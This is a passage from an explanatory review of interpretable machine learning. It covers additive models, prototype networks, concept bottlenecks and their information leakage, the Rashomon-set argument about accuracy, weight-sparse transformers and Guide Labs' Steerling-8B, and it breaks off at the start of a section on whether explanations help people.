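Points suit yes-or-no features, but income is a quantity, and its effect may rise steeply at first and then level off. A *generalised additive model* learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results:

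F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A loan officer would look up the applicant's income on one curve and their age on another, then add the two values to the constant f₀. Each curve completely describes what its feature does in the model. Caruana and colleagues' later pneumonia model exposed the asthma pattern in this way.

The sum leaves no room for combinations of features. A later version therefore adds terms for chosen pairs, as Gao and colleagues describe:

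F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can read a pairwise term as a table or a heat map. *Explainable boosting machines*, a widely used version, learn all of these terms by *boosting*, which builds a model out of many small corrections:

1. Start by predicting the average for everyone.
2. Pick one feature and fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using that feature alone. Add a small fraction of the result to the feature's curve.
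3. Move to the next feature, and go round all of them thousands of times.
4. Freeze the curves, find the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most, and fit a term for each of those pairs in the same way.

Each tree in the first stage uses only one feature, so all the trees for a given feature add up to a single curve, however many there are.

For the invented lender, with the four kinds of applicant equally common, the average score is 35. The curve for income settles at +20 for adequate and −20 for inadequate, and the curve for debt at +15 and −15. That is the additive formula from earlier, 40 × I + 30 × D, written another way. It leaves these errors:

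| Adequate income (I) | Low debt (D) | Lender's score | Sum of the curves | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| yes | no | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| no | yes | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 70 | +10 |

The pairwise term only has to supply the last column. It adds 10 points when the two answers match and subtracts 10 when they differ, which as a formula is 10 × (2I − 1) × (2D − 1). Adding this to 40 × I + 30 × D and multiplying out gives:

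10 + 20 × I + 10 × D + 40 × I × D

This is the lender's original formula, and it reproduces all four scores exactly. A person can still read it, since it adds just one table with four entries. The fit had to be exact here because the table has an entry for every kind of applicant. If the lender also gave a bonus only to applicants who had all three of adequate income, low debt and a steady job, pairwise terms might not be enough to reproduce the scores.

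Building a model to be interpretable removes any doubt about what it computes, but people still have to choose how to divide the credit for a combination of inputs. The curves and the formula are both exact, yet adequate income is worth 40 points on average in the curves and 20 plus the bonus in the formula.

The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 190 with twenty features to 4,950 with a hundred, and nobody will study thousands of heat maps. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, address this by training their model to use few terms. The model has a separate small neural network for each feature and each pair, with constraints that also make the curves smooth and stop chosen curves from changing direction. Each network takes only one or two inputs, so an actuary can plot its output for every possible value without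 having to understand its weights.

### Prototype networks

A curve for each feature is useless for photographs, because the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin starts instead from how experts explain what they see in an image, which is often by pointing to its parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network on this idea, ProtoPNet. It stores *prototypes*, which are typical parts of each class, and classifies a new photograph by how closely its own parts resemble them. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describe the steps:

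1. An ordinary image network turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of activations for each cell.
2. The next layer measures the distance between each cell's activations and each prototype, which is a list of the same length. A small distance means a high similarity.
3. The last layer multiplies each prototype's similarity to the photograph by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class.

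Training requires only the species of each bird, not labels for heads or wings. The constraint is a step that Rudin and colleagues call prototype projection, which moves every prototype to the nearest patch of a training image from the same class, so that a user can look at each prototype as a real piece of a photograph. If the network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the user may see that its head resembled a stored head and its wing bars resembled stored wing bars. The network added up those similarities to get its answer, so they are not an explanation constructed afterwards.

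ProtoPNet shows the user which image patches resemble its learned prototypes, but not why it judged them similar, because it compares activations rather than the pictures the user sees. Someone who sees two bird heads side by side may assume that the shape of the beak matched, when the network responded to the colour or the blur. On chest X-rays, two patches could match because the same type of scanner produced them, and the display would not reveal this. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* tries to fill this gap with a method for explaining the learned prototypes after training, which adds a post-training explanation to a network that was supposed to explain itself.

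The heat maps that show where a match occurred are also coarser than they look. Software enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and its activations may depend on pixels outside that square. According to Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), the prototypes can be repetitive too. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, they group the activations of large pre-trained vision models to get more distinct parts, but users still have to guess what two matching patches have in common.

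### Concept bottlenecks

Prototypes have no names, unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two stages, with the concepts in between:

prediction = f(g(x))

In their main example, x is an X-ray of a knee. The first stage, g, estimates ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage, f, turns the ten estimates into a grade for the severity of arthritis. Training uses two losses, so every X-ray needs labels for the concepts as well as the grade:

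(error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts)

Developers can train both stages jointly by minimising this sum. They can also train g first and then f on its estimates, or train f separately on the true concepts.

The radiologist can read the ten estimates and change them. Suppose the second stage were 1.5 × (narrowing) + 1 × (bone spur), and the first stage estimated 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for a spur. The grade would be 1.2. If the radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its estimate to 0, the grade falls to 0.3.

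Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing estimates with radiologists' labels; no radiologist used the system in the study. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But when the researchers set λ very low, the estimates matched their concepts less closely, and replacing all of them with the true values slightly increased the error.

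The study also compared this approach with using linear probes to look for the same concepts in an ordinary network after training. The probes' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' labels, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck's. If people know in advance which concepts matter, it seems better to train the network to predict them than to hope it has learned them.

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some developers have a language model suggest the concepts, then use a model trained on captioned images to estimate which ones are present in each image. Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that the resulting labels are only as reliable as the second model.

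#### How information leaks through

A bottleneck is supposed to pass on only the named concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it often passes on much more information. They trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer to both questions was now always no, so the second stage should have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

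This happened because the concepts were probabilities, which can carry extra information to the second stage, an effect researchers call *leakage*. The first stage might give a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the two look alike, and give a 0 almost no chance. Both probabilities amount to "not a 4", but the second stage can learn that digits slightly like a 4 tend to be odd. In general, a concept's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it carries information about where the input lies relative to other inputs.

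Leakage makes the second stage misleading to interpret. If a model's estimate of "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, that does not show that tremors themselves do, because the estimate may also contain other information.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried three obvious remedies and found that none was enough:

- **Training the concept stage first**, without the final labels. The digit model had been trained in this way and leaked anyway. Joint training can be worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a jointly trained model with a single concept made far smaller errors than a predictor that received the true value of that concept.
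- **Adding unlabelled spare neurons** to hold whatever the concepts miss. The spare neuron did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled ones still carried information about each other.
- **Removing correlations between concepts.** Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

#### Yes-or-no concepts

A stricter remedy is to round each probability to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. The rounded answers are called *hard* concepts, and the original probabilities *soft* concepts. In the digit example, every answer would become no, so the second stage would have no leaked information to use. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Soft concepts gave high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage, and hard concepts brought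 it back down to about 50%.

Rounding the concept scores can greatly reduce accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six bottleneck designs on several sets of photographs. One set has only 40 concepts for 158 kinds of object, and even a predictor trained on the true concepts was right 12% of the time. On that set, the models with hard (rounded) concepts scored 9–10% and those with soft concepts scored 71–75%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from something other than whether each concept was present.

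Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in the hard models. Their score compares how much each concept's estimate reveals about the label with how much its true value reveals, then averages the results across concepts. Because it considers concepts one at a time, the score could miss information spread over many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an input than one would expect. A low score can also have a worse cause, as in a design reported in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that scored close to zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

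Hard concepts do not ensure that the first stage uses the right part of the image either. Alshami and colleagues tested the models on artificial pictures of birds in which one feature had been swapped for another. The models recognised the new feature in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than chance, although their concept predictions were 72–96% accurate on ordinary photographs. They had probably learned to recognise the species and then predict the concepts that go with it. The way the photographs are labelled may encourage this. Koh and colleagues, for example, gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network that recognises a crow can predict black wings without using any information from the wings.

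Recent designs try to keep hard concepts while losing less accuracy. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept doesn't change the others, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park's model learns typical combinations of concepts, and a correction makes the combinations that agree with it more likely. Suppose there are two equally likely combinations, and a black crown and a black throat each have a 90% chance in the first and a 10% chance in the second. The chance of a black throat is then 50%. Once the user confirms a black crown, the first combination becomes 90% likely, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The model identified the species correctly in 72% of bird photographs, compared with 67% for an ordinary hard bottleneck. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the bottleneck into a tree of smaller decisions, each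 with its own few concepts, which leaves less room for leakage at any one point.

#### Living with leakage

These designs still cannot use information that the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs another source of information. It concludes that developers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. The proposed method adds a third loss, the error in the final prediction when every concept is set to its true value. This pushes the model to use its other activations only for information the concepts lack.

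Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs, using a model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. The model identified 73% of species, compared with 48% for a bottleneck designed not to leak, and it improved when users corrected its concepts. For each species, its five most heavily weighted inputs included on average 4.3 of the five that the stricter bottleneck used. Without the third loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

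This is good evidence that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that most claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable. That goes too far, because developers can measure coverage in Guide Labs' sense. The gap between 48% and 73% suggests that much of this model's success depends on information outside the named concepts.

Corrections are also less safe than this result implies, because a doctor will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that with the third loss, 91% of the sequences of corrections they tried made the prediction worse at some point. For example, the concept stage might tend to miss bone spurs in blurred X-rays, and the unlabelled activations might have learned to compensate by raising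 the grade of blurred images. If a radiologist then marks the spur as present, the model counts it twice.

Verghese and colleagues add a further penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error:

penalty = max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful step to 51%, and the average size of the worst step by 93%. Most of the remaining harm was therefore slight, but a user still cannot assume that every true correction will help. The researchers also ordered the corrections at random, which a doctor would not do.

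Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs put a similar layer into their language model, with more than 33,000 named concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The next section covers how much this reduces performance.

### When a readable type is unreadable

No model is interpretable just because of its type, so Lipton's warning about linear models with thousands of features applies to all of these designs. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and so can an additive model with thousands of pairwise terms or a bottleneck whose concepts carry information that their names don't describe. A company that tells a regulator it uses an additive model has therefore not shown that people can understand how it sets its prices.

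Laub and colleagues suggest that experts in insurance first list what a model must let people see, such as the exact effect of each feature, which pairs of features interact, and how important each feature is. They then count a model as interpretable only if it meets every requirement. One requirement is that the model include only features that matter, so an insurer's additive model with 4,950 heat maps would fail, even though a person could read any one of the maps.

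## Does an interpretable model predict less well?

Many organisations use black boxes because they expect a readable model to make more mistakes. The statistician Leo Breiman stated this belief in 2001: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." If Breiman was right, a hospital that insists on a readable model will misdiagnose some patients whom a black box would have diagnosed correctly. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. By 2018 Rudin had worked on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not found one that needed a complete black box.

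The best model that obeys a constraint cannot fit the training examples better than the best model without it, so in this narrow sense there is always a trade-off. This is why the lender's additive formula could not reproduce all four scores. But a model should be judged on new examples, where a flexible model can lose its advantage because it also fits chance patterns in the training data. Which effect is larger depends on the data, so the answer for loan records may not hold for photographs.

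### Why a simple model may be among the best

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) draws the main argument against Breiman's belief from Breiman's own work. Breiman noticed that many very different models often predict about equally well on the same data, which he called the *Rashomon effect*. The *Rashomon set* is all the models of a given kind that perform about as well as the best one.

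Suppose the invented lender looks back at 100 loans. Forty borrowers had both adequate income and low debt, and all repaid. Forty had neither, and none repaid. Ten had only adequate income, ten had only low debt, and half of each group repaid. The table shows how often four simple rules would have been right about these borrowers. The last column assumes instead that all ten people with only adequate income repaid and none of the ten with only low debt did.

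| The rule approves people with | Correct if half of each mixed group repaid | Correct if income decided the mixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| adequate income | 90% | 100% |
| low debt | 90% | 80% |
| both | 90% | 90% |
| at least one of the two | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, none of the four rules fits the records better than the others. A neural network with the same two features could not do better than 90% either, because people with identical records later did different things. In the second case, one rule fits best.

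*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the argument a formal basis, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, summarise it. In outline:

1. Take a large class of complicated models, such as deep decision trees, and a class of simple ones within it, such as trees that ask only a few questions.
2. Assume that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, where the distance measures how far apart the two functions are.
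3. Fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. A ball is all the models within δ of the one at its centre.
4. By the assumption, each ball contains a simple model. Because the ball is inside the Rashomon set, that model is also accurate.

There are therefore at least as many simple, accurate models as balls. If the set is too small to hold even one ball, the argument does not guarantee that such a model exists.

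### When the argument applies

The argument depends on a large Rashomon set, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) identifies noise as one cause of large sets. An outcome is noisy if it varies among people with identical records. For example, whether someone released from prison commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. When outcomes are noisy, flexible models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers who notice this in testing switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class perform close to the best.

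Even then, the argument shows only that a simple model exists, and someone still has to find it. CART, Breiman's 1984 program for building decision trees, picks one question at a time without optimising the whole tree. Rudin and colleagues report that it rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when rerun on many samples of the data. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, but Rudin thinks that grade applies to CART and not to decision trees in general. Newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

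Breiman also compared neural networks with linear models, which may be too rigid for the task. In a linear model, the risk of reoffending must change by the same amount with each year of age, whereas Rudin expects it to fall and then level off. An additive model can represent that with a curve and is still easy to read. The pneumonia project is consistent with linear models being too rigid. Its neural networks clearly beat logistic regression, and the readable model that Caruana and colleagues later trained on the project's records used curves.

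Another gap in the argument is that a mathematically simple model may not be readable. A polynomial of degree 3 is simpler than one of degree 10, but nobody could follow either one if it had fifty features.

The argument gives no such assurance when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Rudin gives the example of photographs, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Some noise-free problems, such as recognizing handwritten digits, still have large Rashomon sets because the classes are so different that almost any method can separate them. But Rudin accepts that very complex networks now dominate image recognition and language.

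The same reasoning explains why imitating a black box can be harder than replacing it. A surrogate has to match the black box's outputs, which contain no noise because the same input always gives the same score. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when people explain a model they have already chosen, but not when they train a simple model on noisy records. The additive formula g differed from the lender's model by 10 points for every applicant, but it might still predict repayment just as well.

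### Loans, arrests and insurance

The rule list that Angelino and colleagues trained on records from Broward County uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. Rudin reports that its true and false positive rates there are similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that the rule list would match a neural network. Rudin also cites studies from 2013 and 2017 that compared standard and interpretable machine learning directly. They found the two about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, for several definitions of it and many types of crime.

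A long questionnaire may also be less accurate in practice than in tests. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The models used 23 features to predict whether people would default on a loan.

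| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The additive model at the bottom is the one built to be interpretable. It scores each category of features, such as late payments, with a small model and then combines the results. The accuracy figures have a margin of about two percentage points, so its first place is weak evidence that it predicts best, but the neural network and the boosted trees show no sign of having gained accuracy by being harder to interpret. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72% accuracy, and a program found it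 in 8.1 seconds.

FICO released the data in 2018 for a contest in explaining black boxes. The organisers told entrants to build a black box first, but one team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes.

The result probably applies less widely than Rudin and colleagues suggest. They take it as a good sign for other high-stakes problems, but they describe the people in the data as an unusually difficult group with a high risk of default. According to their own theory, simple models should do best on groups whose behaviour is hard to predict. Small differences in accuracy can also matter, since one percentage point is 10,000 decisions for a lender with a million applicants.

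In a more recent insurance study, Laub and colleagues compared their additive model, made of small neural networks, with traditional actuarial models and leading black-box methods on artificial and real data. Their model predicted better in most cases. Earlier studies they cite had found neural networks more accurate than the linear models insurers normally use, so the readable models that predicted less well were linear, as with pneumonia.

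Complicated models do predict better on some tabular datasets. Rudin and colleagues note that researchers have compiled collections of "hard" datasets on which methods perform differently, and that such cases are uncommon enough to need collecting. A particular hospital might still have one of the hard datasets, so the sensible check, which they recommend, is to train a black box first and see whether an interpretable model can match it.

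In some projects, interpretability has improved accuracy. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could understand a logistic regression model, and their comments led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions. According to Rudin, this improved predictions far more than changing the method did. A benchmark cannot measure this benefit because its users must leave the data unchanged.

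### Photographs

Rudin reports that prototype networks classify photographs about as accurately as the ordinary networks they are built from. This is encouraging, but only the last step of such a network is readable.

The results for concept bottlenecks are less encouraging. In the comparisons by Alshami and colleagues and by Espinosa Zarlenga described in the previous section, the models that depended more strictly on their named concepts were much less accurate.

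Rudin could fairly answer that the lists of concepts were too short, which is different from a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. But a developer who needs a model this year has to work with the concepts that people have already named and labeled. So for photographs, the trade-off seems real in practice, though better concepts might one day remove it.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

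A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes any one model's reasons look more arbitrary. Rudin and colleagues measured how much four of the credit models relied on particular features. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the applicants and recorded how much the loss rose.

| Model | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of available credit in use |
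|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

These models were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy. Yet the share of available credit in use was the most important of the three features for logistic regression, while the additive model hardly depended on it.

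This can lead to contradictory advice for the same person. An applicant with inadequate income and high debt would be refused under all four rules in the lender's example. To be approved, they would have to raise their income under the first rule, reduce their debt under the second, do both under the third, and do either under the fourth. Each rule was right about 90% of past borrowers. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite research showing that real models with nearly identical accuracy can assign the same feature attributions of opposite sign, and that advice based on one model can fail under another that is just as good.

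This problem differs from the disagreements between LIME and SHAP, which arise from explaining one model in several ways. Here there are several models, and each explanation can be completely faithful to its own. An interpretable model does not solve the problem, because the four rules are already as readable as a model can be. A refused applicant can learn exactly why this lender's rule excluded them, but cannot conclude that the data supported only that reason.

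Rudin and colleagues see an opportunity in having many good models to choose from. Several programs can now find every good model of a simple type, or a large sample of them. For one dataset about reoffending, a program produced the 1,365 best small decision trees, which people can browse with a visual tool. When many models are about equally accurate, developers can choose one that treats groups more equally or agrees better with expert knowledge. They then have to defend their choice, which would otherwise depend on which program they happened to run. Scientists can also measure a feature's importance across the whole set to learn whether it matters in the world and not just in one model.

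Guide Labs addresses the problem by fixing the list of concepts before training, so outputs from two training runs would be explained in the same terms. The explanations could still attribute the same output to different concepts, but such conflicts would be easier to see.

### Language models with almost no connections

Rudin counts language as a problem without noise. That is doubtful for next-token prediction, because the text so far seldom determines the next token. But noise favours simple models mainly because flexible ones fit chance patterns in limited data, which is much less of a problem for a model trained on trillions of tokens. It would be surprising if a small, readable model matched a large language model, and nobody cited here has built one that does. The practical question is how much performance a large model loses when developers constrain it to be interpretable.

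Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured this at OpenAI. A *transformer* is the usual design for a language model, in which attention steps alternate with layers of neurons. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, starting with all the weights and gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread one idea across many neurons.

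To see whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks that require a model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit* that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation and checked that the loss on the task stayed low. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model needed those nodes.

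One task was to close quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

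Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far instead of counting the opening brackets. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit before anyone had seen it, and the complete model made it, which is unusually good evidence for their explanation. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

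Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the total number of parameters stays the same, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

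They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for whether a quotation mark is single or double, and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The sparse model is a surrogate here, and someone would have to check how faithfully it matches the dense model on other tasks.

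#### How many weights have a describable job

Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks do not show that the rest of a sparse model is readable, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

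To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Then they repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the loss and the second no more than 25%. It also had to apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that always applies would recover all of the loss without explaining anything.

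| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary gives the share in sparse models as 12–31%, while *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another version of the work, gives it as 17–35%. The figure depends heavily on the test and on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same throughout. The results are consistent with Goodfire's finding that most neurons in a dense model have one main job, because a neuron can have a clear job even if none of its many incoming weights has one.

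Most of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models. Some may have failed only because the rules could not easily express meanings or refer to distant text. But even the 15% that passed are not fully explained, because a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues chose a lighter constraint for Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' model with 8 billion parameters. They left most of the network unrestricted and made only its last stage readable. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, so it fills in hidden tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right.

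The readable stage is the *concept module*, a kind of concept bottleneck. Ordinarily, a language model multiplies its final activations h by a set of weights W for each possible token to get that token's logit. The concept module first splits h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, as in a sparse autoencoder, and the module adds up these directions in proportion to how active the concepts are. Because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, it splits in the same way:

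logit = (named concepts · W) + (unnamed concepts · W) + (remainder · W)

Suppose the token is "ballot". The concept "elections" has an activity of 0.9 and would add 3 to the logit at full activity, so it adds 2.7. "Cookery" has an activity of 0.2 and would subtract 1, so it subtracts 0.2. If the unnamed concepts add 1 and the remainder adds 0.5, the logit is 4. The sum is exact, so removing "elections" from it would lower the logit by 2.7.

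The module has more than 33,000 named concepts. Software extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into a standard list, and labelled the training text with them. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well different names fitted each concept's characteristic words. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The software's names therefore seem to suit topics in documents, but the test does not show that the model's own variables carry no other information.

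#### The cost in performance

To measure how much the module worsens prediction, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. It used two designs, diffusion and the usual left-to-right kind. For diffusion models, ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it, so in these runs the models with the module were catching up as they grew. Guide Labs concludes that the module worsens prediction by a small amount that stays fixed as the model grows.

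Guide Labs acknowledges that part of the catching up happens because the module's share of the model shrinks as models grow. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. The forecast based on small models was also slightly optimistic, with a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B and an actual loss of 2.72.

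Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, most of which were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. The figures are average scores on standard tests before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to answer requests. The two columns average different sets of tests, so a lower score in the second column does not mean a model got worse.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
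|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% behind, as Guide Labs says. Afterwards it is about 26% behind. Less training could account for much of either gap, but the models also differ in their data and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the concept module's effect on performance. The small paired runs are better evidence of that effect. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models can compete, which is another reason to give the paired runs more weight than a comparison with models it chose.

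#### What stays hidden

The module shows which concepts raised a logit, but not how the layers before it computed which concepts were present. Those layers are as opaque as in any other language model.

The unnamed concepts are also opaque, and there are far more of them than named ones. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 89% of the instruction-tuned model's output scores, but this figure includes the unnamed ones. In the "ballot" example, the same measure would give 87.5%, although the named concepts supply only 62.5% (2.5 of the 4 points). Instruction tuning also nearly doubled a measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which makes it harder to tell whether a named concept gets the right share of the credit.

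Steerling-8B is also much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. Before instruction tuning, it solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test, while leading models now work as agents on whole software projects. Guide Labs compared it with small models released between 2023 and early 2025. The scaling runs give some reason to expect that adding a concept module to a much larger model would reduce its performance only slightly, but the evidence so far covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

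## Do explanations help people make better use of models?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not improve anyone's decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers usually give one group of people a model's predictions and another group the same predictions with explanations, then compare how well the two groups do.

### What counts as help

An explanation could help in four ways. People might rely on the model more when it is right, or overrule it more often when it is wrong. Someone examining the model might find a fault, such as a shortcut. A person affected by a decision might be better able to contest it.

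Greater trust is not one of these, because people may come to trust the model's mistakes too. On a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of people working with a model is

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Here p is the share of the model's predictions that are right, R is the share of right predictions that people accept, and W is the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and people accept 70% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 66%. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, their accuracy rises to 72%. But they are no better at noticing when the model is wrong, and they would have reached 80% by accepting every prediction. If the model were right only half the time, the extra trust would not have raised their accuracy.

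Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found that the model alone would have done better in every one. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time without a model and 74.6% of the time with a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

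A better measure is whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones. For language models that write out their reasoning, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also proposes measuring whether people can find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### People and a model of similar ability

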